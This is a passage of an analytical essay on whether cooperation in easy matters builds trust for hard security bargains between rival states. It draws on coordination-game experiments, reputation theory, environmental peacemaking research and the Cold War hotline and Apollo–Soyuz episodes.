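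From the second period on, all 24 picked 7 in the weak-link game. When the dilemma began, 17 of them (71%) picked 7 again. In the control group, 15% picked 7 in the first period of their first dilemma and 30% in the first period of their second. Camerer and Knez explain the difference by precedent. Two people who have reached the best outcome together expect each other to aim for it again, and act accordingly. Camerer and Knez also paid the students for correctly guessing their partner's choice, and 20 of the 24 guessed 7, which suggests that the students weren't just repeating a familiar number.

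The effect faded by the fifth period, when only 9 of the 24 still picked 7, although that was well above the 2 of 20 in the control group. It also seemed to depend on how the dilemma looked. Another 22 students moved from the weak-link game to a dilemma with three choices, numbered 1 to 3, which paid the same as 1, 4 and 7 had in the longer version. Half of them opened with the most cooperative choice, compared with 29% and 42% in the first and second dilemmas of a control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Camerer and Knez conclude that even when the payoffs are related in the same way, a precedent carries over mainly between activities that people would describe alike. They add that rock climbing may therefore do little for trust at the office, though they "wouldn't bet heavily" on it.

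Their caution is justified, because the control group for the three-choice dilemma came from the California Institute of Technology and every other group came from the University of Chicago. Part of that comparison may therefore reflect differences between the two student bodies. Among the Chicago students alone, 17 of 24 cooperated at first when the numbering matched and 11 of 22 when it didn't, a difference that chance could easily produce.

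Camerer and Knez also ran the experiment with groups of three, who find it much harder to reach 7 in the weak-link game. Eleven of the 15 students from successful groups opened the dilemma with 7, compared with 4 of the 18 from unsuccessful ones. Camerer and Knez report a similar result by T. K. Ahn and colleagues, in which players who had reached the efficient outcome in all eight stag hunts cooperated 65% of the time in a later dilemma, while those who had never reached it cooperated 16% of the time.

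These comparisons are weaker evidence than the one between the 24 students and their control group, because a player can reach an efficient outcome eight times only by choosing it each time. Players with good records may have been more cooperative to begin with. *Coordination and Cooperation*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, supports this possibility. It reports that people who choose the risky but efficient option in a stag hunt are significantly more likely to cooperate in indefinitely repeated games, and suggests that they are less troubled by uncertainty about what others will do. Willingness to take that risk helps start cooperation, but an exploiter may also have it.

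### Strangers and one changed payoff

Duffy and Fehr (2017), in *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games*, compared stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas that differed only in the payoff for cheating a cooperator. In every version, two cooperators earned 20 cents each, two cheats earned 10 cents each, and a player who cooperated with a cheat earned nothing. Cheating a cooperator paid 10 or 15 cents in the stag hunts and 25 or 30 cents in the prisoner's dilemmas.

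The researchers recruited 140 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh and divided them into 14 groups of ten. In every round, a computer paired the members of each group at random without telling them who their partners were. After each round a student rolled a die, and the sequence ended on a six, so there was a five-in-six chance of another round. This made lasting cooperation possible in principle, even in the dilemma. If each player cooperates until cheated and then cheats every later partner, a single act of cheating spreads through the group and eventually reaches the person who began it.

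Each group played about 30 rounds of one game, then about 30 of the other, and then returned to the first. The table shows how often players cooperated in each stage, with the payoff for cheating a cooperator in brackets.

| Order of games | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt (10), dilemma (30), stag hunt (10) | 99% | 7% | 100% |
| Dilemma (30), stag hunt (10), dilemma (30) | 11% | 99% | 9% |
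| Stag hunt (15), dilemma (25), stag hunt (15) | 68% | 5% | 67% |
| Dilemma (25), stag hunt (15), dilemma (25) | 10% | 63% | 12% |

Cooperation depended on the payoffs of the current game, regardless of earlier play. Groups with a nearly perfect record in the stag hunt cheated in the dilemma about as much as groups that had never played anything else. Students who came from the stag hunt also cooperated less in the opening round. In the harsher dilemma, 40% of them cooperated, compared with 60% of those who played the dilemma first. In the milder dilemma, the figures were 28% and 43%.

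Duffy and Fehr had also asked the students how many others they expected to cooperate. On average, students expected 88% to cooperate before the easier stag hunt, but the same students expected only 49% to cooperate in the dilemma. Students were more likely to cooperate if they expected more cooperation from others or had cooperated in the first round of the session. The amount of cooperation they had experienced during the stag hunts made no measurable difference. Duffy and Fehr conclude that players respond to the incentives of the current game and make little use of precedent.

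A record of cheating carried over to the next game in only two of the 14 groups, and a record of cooperation carried over in none. One group went on cheating when its dilemma became a stag hunt. Another drifted into cheating during its stag hunt and kept cheating through the dilemma and the final stag hunt. Both groups were playing the pair of games whose payoffs differed less. Duffy and Fehr concede that students may have thought the experimenters wanted them to react to the change of game, since one payoff changed and the screen showed the two games in different colours. They doubt this explains everything, because students played the dilemma much the same way whether it came first or second.

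### Groups that come to care about each other

*Prior interaction, identity, and cooperation in the Inter-group Prisoner's Dilemma* (Cason, Lau and Mui, 2019) studies cooperation between groups, which is relevant here because governments are groups. Two teams played a prisoner's dilemma against each other once. The cooperation rate was 8% without any earlier contact and 42% when members of the two teams had first played a coordination game together.

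Cason and colleagues attribute the improvement to a change in the players' preferences. A survey after the experiment and an analysis of the teams' chat messages both showed that success in the coordination game made people care more about members of the other team. Their related paper, *Identity, Bounded Rationality, and Coordination in the Inter-Group Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that such concern can turn a prisoner's dilemma over money into a stag hunt.

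In Duffy and Fehr's milder prisoner's dilemma, a player who cares moderately about the partner's earnings has stag hunt preferences. Suppose the player values each cent the partner earns at half a cent of their own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 20 + 10 = 30 to that player, and cheating a cooperator is worth only 25, so the player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator. Against a partner who cheats, cooperating is worth 12.5 and cheating 15, so the player still prefers to cheat. The same result holds if the player values the partner's cent at anything between a quarter and two thirds of a cent. Below a quarter, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma.

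Here the easy game made some players who would have cheated prefer to cooperate. Kydd's model doesn't allow for this change because it treats players' types as fixed.

The related paper, apparently on the same experiment, reports that letting the teams communicate before the dilemma raised cooperation further, to 700% above the level without contact. If the increase is measured from the same 8.3% starting point, about two thirds of teams cooperated. Acharya and Ramsay's model, in which talk seldom helps, does not include changes in the players' concern for each other.

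### Why the results differ

Rusch and Lütge (2016) provide the most useful evidence on this in *Spillovers from Coordination to Cooperation*. In one experiment, they compared prisoner's dilemmas placed among a series of stag hunts with an unbroken series of dilemmas, and varied whether players kept the same partner or changed partners at random every round. The stag hunts raised cooperation in the dilemmas only when players kept the same partner.

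That fits the other results, since Camerer and Knez kept their pairs together and found an improvement, while Duffy and Fehr shuffled theirs and found none. Players with a fixed partner can learn from how that person behaved before, and cheating may spoil their later games together. In Rusch and Lütge's design, more stag hunts could follow a dilemma, so players had later cooperation to protect. But Rusch and Lütge saw no sign that failure in the dilemmas led to failure in the stag hunts, so partners apparently didn't punish each other in that way. Cooperation also declined over time even when partners stayed the same.

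*Cooperation Spillovers in Coordination Games* reports that a cooperative record in a fairly easy coordination game carried over to a harder one, even when the group's membership changed, though less strongly. It also reports that failure in the harder game didn't spread to the easier one. Both games were coordination problems, so a player who expected others to cooperate did best by cooperating too. When players can gain by cheating, that expectation is no longer enough, and a player who can't recognize a partner has little else to rely on.

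Similarity between the games explains less than Camerer and Knez's results suggest. They found the larger effect where the choices had the same numbers, but Duffy and Fehr found no carry-over between two games that had identical choices and differed in a single payoff. One possible reason is that the change was easy for Duffy and Fehr's students to see. They knew both payoff tables from the start, and colours marked which one applied. Camerer and Knez's students received an unfamiliar table of 49 payoffs with the same numbers along its edges, and some may have expected the old pattern to continue because they hadn't yet worked out what cheating would earn. Cooperation fell from 71% to 38% over the next four periods, which would fit with some of them learning this. No experiment described here tests that explanation directly.

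The length of the hard game also matters. The 71% and 42% figures both describe a first or only encounter with the dilemma, when the effect of a good record has had the least time to fade. Cason and colleagues' teams played the dilemma once, so their result doesn't show how long a shared coordination game would restrain teams that faced the same temptation every month.

### Letting the stakes grow in one game

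Another way to move from easy to hard is to keep the same game and raise the stakes. The economist Joel Watson formalized the argument for this in papers published in 1999 and 2002. In his models, two partners are each unsure whether the other means to cheat, and they raise the stakes over time. A partner that cheats early gains little and ends the relationship, and the victim loses little. If the stakes start low enough, two well-meaning partners can reach full cooperation even if each trusted the other little at first. Kydd reached a similar conclusion for two rounds, but Watson's models allow many levels of stakes.

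Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, asked whether starting small is always better than risking everything at once. In each round of their game, a sender chooses how much to risk on a receiver, who either repays or cheats. The table gives the payoffs in points for the basic version, with the sender's first.

| Sender risks | Receiver repays | Receiver cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24, 15 | 24, 15 |
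| A small stake | 32, 22 | 20, 42 |
| A medium stake | 44, 36 | 12, 72 |
| A large stake | 56, 42 | 0, 80 |

After each round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner, so a match lasted four rounds on average. One receiver in eight was a computer that always repaid, and everyone knew this. Receivers' payoffs shrank by a third each round, so future rounds were worth less to them than to senders.

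Suppose first that the sender can choose only between the large stake and nothing, and that every human receiver is an exploiter. Never risking anything earns the sender 24 points a round, or 96 over an average match. Risking the large stake earns 224 with a partner that always repays. With an exploiter the sender gets nothing in the first round and 24 in each later one, or 72 in all. The risk is worth taking if

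72 + 152t > 96, which means t > 15.8%,

where t is the sender's trust. With one reliable receiver in eight, trust is 12.5%, so the sender stays out.

When smaller stakes are available, the sender can start with the small one. If one repayment always earned the medium stake, every exploiter would repay once to steal more later, and the sender would learn nothing from the repayment. In the equilibrium that Kartal and colleagues describe, the sender therefore repeats the small stake about 79% of the time after a first repayment. Exploiters then gain less by waiting, and only 27% of them repay the first time. A first repayment raises the sender's estimate that the receiver is trustworthy from 12.5% to about 34%. Later the sender risks the medium stake, which exploiters always keep, so anyone who repays it can safely receive the large one. Starting small earns the sender about 105 points on average,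 compared with 96 for staying out.

Starting small can also reduce earnings. If most receivers are honest, a sender who starts with small stakes spends several rounds earning little with a partner who would have repaid the large stake at once. Kartal and colleagues prove that starting small leaves both sides better off when trust is low, but that over some range of higher trust the two sides together earn more if the sender must choose between everything and nothing. In that range, the option of small steps hurts the receiver, since having more options never leaves the sender worse off.

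They tested this with 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz. Four versions of the game varied the payoffs, and in one, three computers that always cheated joined each group of eight receivers. The table's first column of figures gives the share of human receivers who would have to be honest for an all-or-nothing sender to gain by taking the risk. The other columns give the two sides' joint gains, on a scale where 0 means the sender never risks anything and 1 means every large stake is risked and repaid.

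| Version | Honest share needed | Graded stakes | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.8% | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Larger losses from cheating | 15.0% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Smaller gains from repayment | 23.8% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Smaller gains, three cheating computers | 41.7% | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The differences in the first and last rows are statistically significant. Starting small helped when the risk of meeting a cheat was greatest and hurt when that risk was low. Even where it helped, joint gains were only 13% of what full cooperation would have produced.

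Senders mostly began as the theory predicts, choosing the small stake 54% to 69% of the time. One small success was weak evidence that a receiver would repay a larger stake. In the basic version, 59% of human receivers repaid a small opening stake, but only 29% repaid a medium one and 24% a large one. Receivers also tended to be more trustworthy when senders had to choose all or nothing, so people may respond less generously to a partner who is visibly hedging.

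People also find it hard to choose the right pace. Camerer and Knez describe experiments by the economist Roberto Weber, who started with pairs playing a coordination game and added newcomers one at a time. When he added them slowly, groups of up to twelve kept much of the cooperation that groups of that size normally lose. When players controlled the pace, they added people far too quickly and the groups failed.

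### The conditions two governments would meet

Rival governments deal with the same partner for decades, and in the laboratory this condition helped carry-over most clearly. In other respects they are closer to the students who showed none. Defence ministries and intelligence services work out what a rival would gain by breaking an agreement, so they will see the change from a harmless bargain to a dangerous one at least as clearly as Duffy and Fehr's students saw the changed payoff. The hard bargain will also rarely resemble the easy one, since an agreement on warheads has little in common with a scientific exchange. That too counts against carry-over if Camerer and Knez are right that it is more likely when the games look alike.

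Governments are less likely than students to cooperate because they care about the other side. In the dilemma above, the temptation to defect disappears only if a player values the partner's gain at least a quarter as much as their own. Officials answer to their own citizens, and few could defend valuing a rival's military gains at all. Negotiators may come to like and respect each other, as Cason and colleagues' teams did, but they usually don't decide whether their state complies.

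Some security bargains allow the stakes to rise gradually. States can cut their arsenals in stages, and each stage would tempt an exploiter to hide weapons. But senders in Kartal and colleagues' experiment saw immediately whether the receiver had repaid. A government may take years to discover a hidden arsenal, and until it does, a record of apparent compliance could lead it to risk more with an exploiter. Starting small therefore depends on inspection at every stage, including the first.

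The experiments also don't establish how much a receiver who might cheat values later payoffs. In the basic version, a receiver who valued the future as much as the sender did would earn 168 points by repaying the large stake every time and 125 by cheating, so even one who cared only about money would repay. A government that expects to need its rival's cooperation for decades may likewise keep a large bargain without any earlier success on a small one. That reason to keep the bargain disappears if one act of cheating could settle the rivalry, because the cheat would have no later cooperation to lose.

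## Whether a state's record in one field counts in another

In Kydd's model, each state has one fixed type, so its conduct on the first matter can be evidence about the second. Actual governments are less uniform. Around 2000, the United States paid its NATO bills while falling behind on its United Nations dues, and officials at the two organizations judged its reliability differently. Neither group was wrong, but a rival could have learned little from either payment record about whether the United States would keep an arms treaty.

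### One reputation or several

In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, Downs and Jones (2002) argue against the view that a state has one general reputation for keeping its word, so that breaking any agreement makes every other government warier of signing anything with it. They find versions of this view in work by Robert Keohane, Scott Barrett, and Abram and Antonia Chayes, but concede that many writers waver between it and a narrower one.

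Nobody had defended in detail the idea that a state has a single reputation across all fields, so Downs and Jones worked out two possible defences. The first is that reliability is part of a state's character, as honesty is part of a person's. A state should then be about equally reliable in all its agreements, but states comply at quite different rates with different treaties, even within one field. The second is that states cultivate a good name strategically. However, a strategic state may find it worthwhile to be reliable in one field and careless in another. Other governments would notice, and the state would then have several reputations.

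Downs and Jones compare a state that breaks an agreement to a teenager hired to build a website who turns out to know little about it. An employer who has just met him may decide that he is untrustworthy and shouldn't look after the house either, while one who has known him since childhood will conclude only that he can't program. In the same way, a breach should lower a state's reputation only for agreements that it values no more than the one it broke and that similar events make burdensome to keep.

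For example, suppose an agreement is worth b a year to a state, and complying imposes a burden c, which varies with events. The state complies as long as c is below b. Suppose a minor agreement is worth 2 and a major one 10, and c is the same for both. In a year when c is 5, the state breaks the minor agreement and keeps the major one, so the breach is no reason to doubt the major one. If the state breaks the major agreement, c must be at least 10, so it will break the minor one too.

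Downs and Jones write mainly about breaches, but the same arithmetic applies to compliance. A state that kept the minor agreement every year must have faced costs below 2, and in those years it would have kept the major one too. This is the best argument for starting small, but it holds only if the easy agreement is small because it is worth little, and if it is subject to the same pressures as the hard one. Most easy agreements are easy because they cost almost nothing to keep. If a crisis raises the cost of an arms limit from 1 to 12 and leaves the cost of a hotline at 0.1, ten years of keeping the hotline agreement don't show whether the arms limit would survive.

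The two views therefore lead to different expectations about easy-first diplomacy. The table extends Downs and Jones's argument to agreements that a rival keeps.

| What the rival does | If it has one reputation | If it has separate reputations |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps an easy agreement in an unrelated field | Trust rises on every matter | Trust on security stays the same |
| Keeps a minor agreement under the same pressures as the security bargain | Trust rises on every matter | Trust on security rises, if the rival values the bargain at least as much |
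| Breaks an easy agreement in an unrelated field | Trust falls on every matter | Trust on security stays the same |
| Breaks a minor agreement under the same pressures | Trust falls on every matter | Trust falls only for agreements the rival values no more than that one |

If a state has a separate reputation in each field, easy-first diplomacy is less useful but also less dangerous. If one reputation covered everything, a quarrel over fishing licences could damage an arms treaty. Downs and Jones think such damage is rare. Members of the North Atlantic community stood together against Slobodan Milošević's Yugoslavia while they were arguing over banana sales. When a few Haitian security men turned back an American landing at Port-au-Prince, the United States did not need to reassure Germany that its security guarantee still stood, because German officials would not have thought that Washington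 valued the two commitments equally.

Governments sometimes respond to misconduct in one field by withdrawing cooperation in another. Downs and Jones regard most of these cases as coercion. A government that doubted a rival's reliability would cut back where another breach would do the most damage to itself, while one trying to change the rival's behaviour cuts back where doing so hurts the rival most. When a state cancels scientific exchanges after a border clash, for example, it usually has no new doubts about the scientists' data.

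### How much of the evidence transfers

The disagreement is partly one of degree, and Bayes' rule can express it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a probability r that the rival has the same type in both fields, and otherwise treats its type in the second field as a separate draw with the original odds. Take the earlier example of a costly step that raised trust from 30% to 67%. In a different field, trust rises only to

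r × 67% + (1 − r) × 30%.

If r is 1, as in the single-reputation view, all of the gain in trust transfers to the second field, and if r is 0, none does. If r is 0.25, trust in the second field reaches 39%, which is still too low for the stag hunt. Reaching 50% would require an r of about 0.54, even though the first step was highly informative in its own field.

Downs and Jones give some reasons to expect that cooperation on easy issues will do little to build trust on security between old rivals. Governments do test new states, and states with new regimes, on modest agreements before risking larger ones. Those states lack a long record, so a small success counts for a lot. The effect fades as observers collect evidence field by field, although this takes longer in security, where states have fewer chances to keep or break a promise. The United States and China have each had decades to form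 a detailed opinion of the other.

The subject of the low-stakes agreement matters too. Downs and Jones suspect that shocks to security also upset trade and human rights agreements, while breaches of environmental agreements have narrower implications. If so, a state's security record is a better guide to its conduct on the environment than its environmental record is to its conduct on security, and diplomats who begin with the environment are relying on the weaker inference.

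A state may also cooperate on small matters to win trust that it plans to exploit later, as often happened to the senders in Kartal and colleagues' study. Downs and Jones cite the economist Joel Sobel's formal model of this strategy.

These arguments require governments to make difficult estimates of how much a rival values each agreement and which events would strain it. Downs and Jones concede that real governments may not draw such fine distinctions. Their evidence is a set of examples and a general observation about compliance rates. Those rates would vary across treaties even if each state had a general tendency to comply, as long as each treaty added difficulties of its own.

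*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, a law review article, makes a case for carry-over that doesn't depend on a state having a single reputation across fields. Legal scholars usually treat exclusion from future treaties as the consequence of a breach, which might suggest that law has no power where security is at stake. The article proposes that a breach of international law can also become a focal point (a sign that many governments notice at once) for identifying a security threat. A breach can then damage trust well outside its own field. But it doesn't follow that compliance would reassure other governments, because the mechanism works by identifying threats.

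A record of compliance also leaves out the agreements a state chose not to sign. Rachel Brewster, reviewing a book by the legal scholar Andrew Guzman, distinguishes a reputation for keeping obligations from a reputation as a good global citizen. A state can keep every promise and still be unpopular for refusing to join the International Criminal Court or the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. This is a serious gap for a rival trying to judge motives, because an exploiter that promises only what it was going to do anyway will have a perfect record.

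### Trust that belongs to the person judging

The discussion so far has assumed that observers weigh the record carefully and differ only in the evidence they have. Brian Rathbun, a political scientist, argued in his 2011 book *Trust in International Cooperation* that people also differ in how ready they are to trust at all. Strategic trust is a judgement about the other side's interests, for example that a government will keep a treaty because it needs the trade. Generalized trust is a disposition to expect that most others will return cooperation, before knowing anything particular about them.

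The observers in Downs and Jones have only strategic trust, which they must establish separately for each kind of agreement. People with a lot of generalized trust come closer to treating reliability as one trait, because they bring the same hopeful expectation to every field, and they see success in an easy agreement as confirming that expectation. People with little generalized trust ask what the rival stood to gain, and in an easy agreement the rival usually had something to gain.

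A disposition to trust that didn't come from evidence about the rival won't change much when the rival behaves well, which limits what any gesture can achieve. For the same reason, a government's trust can change sharply after an election even if the rival has done nothing new.

Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) tested part of this in *The Price of Peace*. The usual models treat a signal's cost as a property of the signal, so all observers should draw a similar lesson from it. Kertzer and colleagues proposed that the lesson depends on the observer. They ran two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The people most likely to revise their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least, so costly signals moved Americans' views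 further apart.

The same gesture can widen disagreement even among people who follow Bayes' rule. A dove might start out 50% confident that Iran is a reciprocator. She thinks that 95% of reciprocators would accept inspectors but only 20% of exploiters would, so her confidence rises to 83% when Iran accepts them. A hawk might start at 20%. He agrees about reciprocators but suspects that 85% of exploiters would also let inspectors in, since a cheat could build its bomb somewhere else. His confidence rises only to 22%, so the gap between them grows from 30 points to 61.

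Kertzer and colleagues explain the pattern by motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's outlook and dismiss evidence that doesn't. On that account, the hawk's 85% reflects his resistance to changing his mind more than a considered estimate. A diplomat might persuade a hawk who has a different theory of Iran by securing a better-chosen concession, such as access to the sites he worries about, but a hawk who dismisses whatever doesn't fit will discount that too. The experiments are consistent with motivated scepticism, but polarization alone can't show which kind of hawk the respondents are. They also concern ordinary citizens and one agreement that bitterly divided the American parties, so the effect may be weaker on a less partisan question. However, Yarhi-Milo expected something similar of officials, and the agreement required Iran to give up far more than the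 usual confidence-building measure does, so anyone it didn't persuade is unlikely to be persuaded by an exchange of scientists.

*Quick on the Draw*, another survey experiment with Americans, found that people also give hostile acts more weight than friendly ones. Respondents saw another state's mobilization of a small part of its army as credible evidence of aggression, but they did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. This may be partly reasonable, since a state can send withdrawn troops back. But the finding suggests that one bad incident could outweigh a long run of good ones.

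### When the sceptics hold the vote

A treaty needs the consent of particular people, who may be the least moved by a gesture. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty. In an invented example, all 100 senators vote, and each supports an arms treaty if their trust in the rival exceeds 50%.

| Senators | Trust before the gesture | Trust after it |
|---|---|---|
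| 40 doves | 55% | 80% |
| 20 in the middle | 40% | 55% |
| 40 hawks | 20% | 22% |
| Average | 38% | 52% |

The gesture has worked on average, raising support from 40 votes to 60, but the treaty still fails because it needs 67. Another similar gesture would make the doves more enthusiastic without winning another vote. An opinion poll might show a clear majority for the treaty, and diplomats on both sides could easily take that as proof that confidence-building had succeeded.

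To persuade sceptical hawks, a government that wants the treaty should therefore begin with steps they believe an exploiter would refuse to take. It could also rely more on inspection, or let a leader whom hawks regard as one of their own make the first move.

A president can avoid a Senate vote on an agreement, but this leaves the sceptics' doubts in place. The Obama administration did not submit the Iran nuclear agreement to the Senate as a treaty, and President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018. A rival that knows this history will give less weight to any one administration's offers, so unconvinced sceptics in one country can lower trust in the other.

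### Environmental agreements between rival states

Research on environmental peacemaking can examine whether relations between real rivals improve after an easy agreement, which surveys and games can't show. This research assumes that rivals can work together on rivers or wildlife because such problems cross borders, both sides can gain from solving them, and neither sees its survival as at stake. Böhmelt and Bakaki (2026), in *Peace treaties, environmental provisions and conflict recurrence*, describe the hope that this cooperation will spread to wider political matters as a central claim of the field.

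The broadest test is Ide (2018), *Does environmental peacemaking between states work?*. Ide combined data on the end of international rivalries with data on freshwater agreements and cross-border protected areas. He counted only agreements with concrete provisions for exchange and cooperation, most of which had no more than four signatories. The statistical analysis covers 3,164 dyad-years (one pair of states in one year) between 1946 and 2010. He then compared 20 cases to find which combinations of conditions went with reconciliation, and studied six in detail.

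Rival states were significantly more likely to reconcile in the five years after an environmental agreement. Ide attaches conditions to this finding, which he discusses further in *Environmental Peacemaking and Environmental Peacebuilding in International Politics*. An agreement can speed up a reconciliation or help to "lock in" one that has begun, but it has no effect where none is under way, and it is usually not the most important cause. It works best where both countries are politically stable, people pay attention to the environment, and the two sides have cooperated on it before.

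A related study by Ide and Detges, *International water cooperation and environmental peacemaking* (2018), measured cooperation by friendly dealings over water, such as scientific exchanges, economic support or supportive statements, instead of signed agreements, which may exist only on paper. It covers pairs of states that shared a river basin from 1956 to 2006 and places each pair on a scale that runs from severe rivalry through lesser rivalry, negative peace and warm peace to a security community, whose members no longer imagine fighting each other. Pairs with a larger number of friendly dealings over water in the previous ten years were more likely to move towards the peaceful end in a given year. Among pairs in intense conflict, the relationship was weaker and no longer statistically significant. The end of the Cold War and the arrival of democracy in both states seemed to matter more.

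Both studies found the least carryover between hostile states whose relations haven't started to improve, which is where easy-first diplomacy most needs it. This fits Downs and Jones's suspicion that a state's record on environmental agreements is a poor guide to its conduct on security, and the finding that reassurance works best on people who already want it.

### Which came first

Even the positive result may not mean that agreements cause reconciliation, because rivals whose relations are already improving also sign more agreements. To see how misleading this could be, suppose that agreements have no effect and that, among 1,000 pairs of rivals, relations are improving in 200 and frozen in 800.

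| Pairs | Number | Later reconcile |
|---|---|---|
| Warming, sign an agreement | 100 | 40 |
| Warming, don't sign | 100 | 40 |
| Frozen, sign an agreement | 40 | 2 |
| Frozen, don't sign | 760 | 38 |

Of the 140 pairs that signed, 42 (30%) reconcile, compared with 78 (9%) of the 860 that didn't. Signers reconcile more than three times as often, even though signing had no effect.

A researcher who could see which pairs were warming would compare the signers among them with the non-signers and find a reconciliation rate of 40% in both groups. But warming is hard to measure because it starts in private conversations and comes in degrees, and pairs that are further along are more likely both to sign and to reconcile. Ide's finding that agreements help only where reconciliation has begun would be expected whether agreements speed up reconciliation or merely mark its progress. Case studies can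 help by establishing the order of events. A stronger test would use agreements that rivals signed for reasons unrelated to their politics, such as a flood that hit both.

The leaders of Turkey and Syria decided in the early 2000s to improve relations, then used water projects, including a "Friendship Dam" on the Orontes River, to demonstrate their commitment. Cooperation on flood prevention led to shared hydroelectric projects, so there was some spillover between easy matters. The process collapsed when civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, because the agreements came from a political decision and could not outlast the conditions behind it.

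Israel and Jordan offer better evidence that easy cooperation helps, because they were coordinating over water in the 1980s, before their peace negotiations. Ide reports that they used this coordination to build trust, and that in the 1990s the negotiators often turned to water to make progress when other issues were stuck. Improved relations still opened the way for the talks, but the negotiators already had a working relationship. In Turkey and Syria, academic and civil society networks from earlier low-level cooperation also proved useful once the leaders had changed course.

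A statistical test that looks five years ahead would mostly miss these contacts, because an agreement between rivals with frozen relations might have no effect in that time and still start the tradition of cooperation that Ide found helpful to later agreements. But relations can take decades to improve, and the contacts may never lead to anything. India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty in 1960 and are still rivals.

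## The hotline, Apollo–Soyuz and Gorbachev's concessions, 1963–1989

The United States and the Soviet Union took small cooperative steps when they linked their capitals by teleprinter in 1963 and docked two spacecraft in 1975. The Soviet Union took much larger steps between 1987 and 1989, when it scrapped missiles, left Afghanistan, cut its army and gave up control of its Eastern European allies. Because the rivals were the same throughout, their record allows a rough comparison of how small and large steps affected trust.

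### A teleprinter between two capitals

Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, trace the hotline to 1958, when the economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested to American officials a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders. John F. Kennedy and the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev both liked the idea, but talks stalled until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed the need for it. The Soviet Union had also insisted on treating better communications as part of a single plan for general disarmament. According to the official account printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that created the link, the United States proposed in December 1962 that the two sides could adopt measures against accidental war one at a time. They signed the hotline agreement six months later.

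Washington and Moscow chose teleprinters over telephones for the hotline because a leader speaking in a crisis might say something rash, or an interpreter might mistranslate. Each government wrote in its own language and supplied the coding tapes for its own messages, so neither depended on the other's codes. This arrangement required almost no trust, but it revealed almost nothing about motives, because an exploiter fears an accidental nuclear war as much as a reciprocator does and can ignore the hotline or lie over it when that serves its interests.

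Kennedy (1963), in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, called the hotline a "limited but practical step forward" and hoped that wider agreements would follow. Six weeks later, the two governments and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. But the missile crisis had pushed both governments towards both agreements, and each could monitor the test ban largely with its own instruments. The hotline did not win over Kennedy's opponents either. In their 1964 platform, Republicans complained that he had opened a line to a sworn enemy before opening one to a proven friend.

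The two leaders first used the hotline in earnest during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the first substantive message reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. on 5 June 1967, and that 20 messages passed before the war ended on 10 June. Neither leader had used the line during the three weeks in which the crisis built up, when it might have helped to prevent a war. Simon and Simon suspect that Moscow drafted its first message in advance to gain time for its Arab allies. The message was vague and mentioned fighting only between Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours.

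Some later messages corrected false beliefs. In his *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* of 6 June, Lyndon Johnson protested Soviet press accusations that the United States was taking part in the war. The Soviet government asked its ships in the Mediterranean whether American planes had joined the fighting against Egypt, learned that they hadn't, and dropped the accusation from its media. But Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so American diplomats kept rebutting the charge. Two days later, when Israel attacked the American ship *Liberty*, Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline, and Kosygin passed the information on to Egypt.

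On 10 June Kosygin used the line to threaten that the Soviet Union would take whatever action was necessary, including military action, unless Israel stopped fighting. Johnson's side made no counter-threat and reported that Israel was about to stop. The crisis passed after several more messages in little over three hours. Johnson later told Kosygin that the line had helped to relieve the situation. Simon and Simon think he was only partly right, since Moscow had also used it to stall and to threaten. JTA's *Reader's Digest Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on LBJ During Six-Day War* (1968) relayed the magazine's account of a "war of nerves" in which Moscow indicated that it would risk nuclear war.

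The hotline lasted, and the two governments agreed to modernize it in 1971, 1984 and 1988, even though relations in 1984 were close to their worst since the missile crisis. It remained useful because neither side had to think well of the other to use it.

### Apollo–Soyuz and the end of détente

In 1972, President Richard Nixon and Kosygin agreed on a joint space flight as part of détente, the relaxation of tension between their countries. An Apollo and a Soyuz spacecraft docked in orbit on 17 July 1975, and over two days the crews visited each other, shared meals and carried out experiments.

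Many Americans had expected contact of this kind to make the rivalry safer. *The New Economic Togetherness* (Leites, 1973) collected statements by public figures, most of whom had thought trade with the Soviet Union harmful only a few years earlier. By 1973 the prevailing belief was that more exchange and contact made conflict less likely. Leites was sceptical, and set "Our Hopes" beside "Their Calculations".

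*American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism*, a review of polls, reports that American opinion of the Soviet Union improved from the 1950s until 1973, when a majority had fairly neutral feelings and nearly a fifth liked the country. Opinion then fell sharply, reaching its low point just after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. The Apollo–Soyuz flight in 1975 came two years into this decline and did not reverse it. The flight may have slowed the decline, but no poll cited in the review isolates its effect.

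The politics of 1975 suggest that the goodwill did not spread far. Past Daily's *America and the Soviet Union* describes growing complaints as early as 1974 that Moscow was using better relations to extend its influence abroad. On 1 August 1975, about a week after the Apollo crew came home, President Gerald Ford signed the Helsinki Final Act, a set of principles on European borders, cooperation and human rights. Critics in Congress and among Americans of Eastern European descent said he had given the Soviets too much and asked too little of them. Later that year the Soviet Union backed Cuban troops in Angola's civil war. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to set aside SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons that he had signed six months earlier.

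Even a Soviet government that meant to exploit American trust would have had every reason to take part in the Apollo–Soyuz flight. The Soviets gained prestige and a close look at American engineering, and they gave up nothing they needed in Angola or Afghanistan. The flight therefore gave Americans little reason to become more trusting of Soviet aims.

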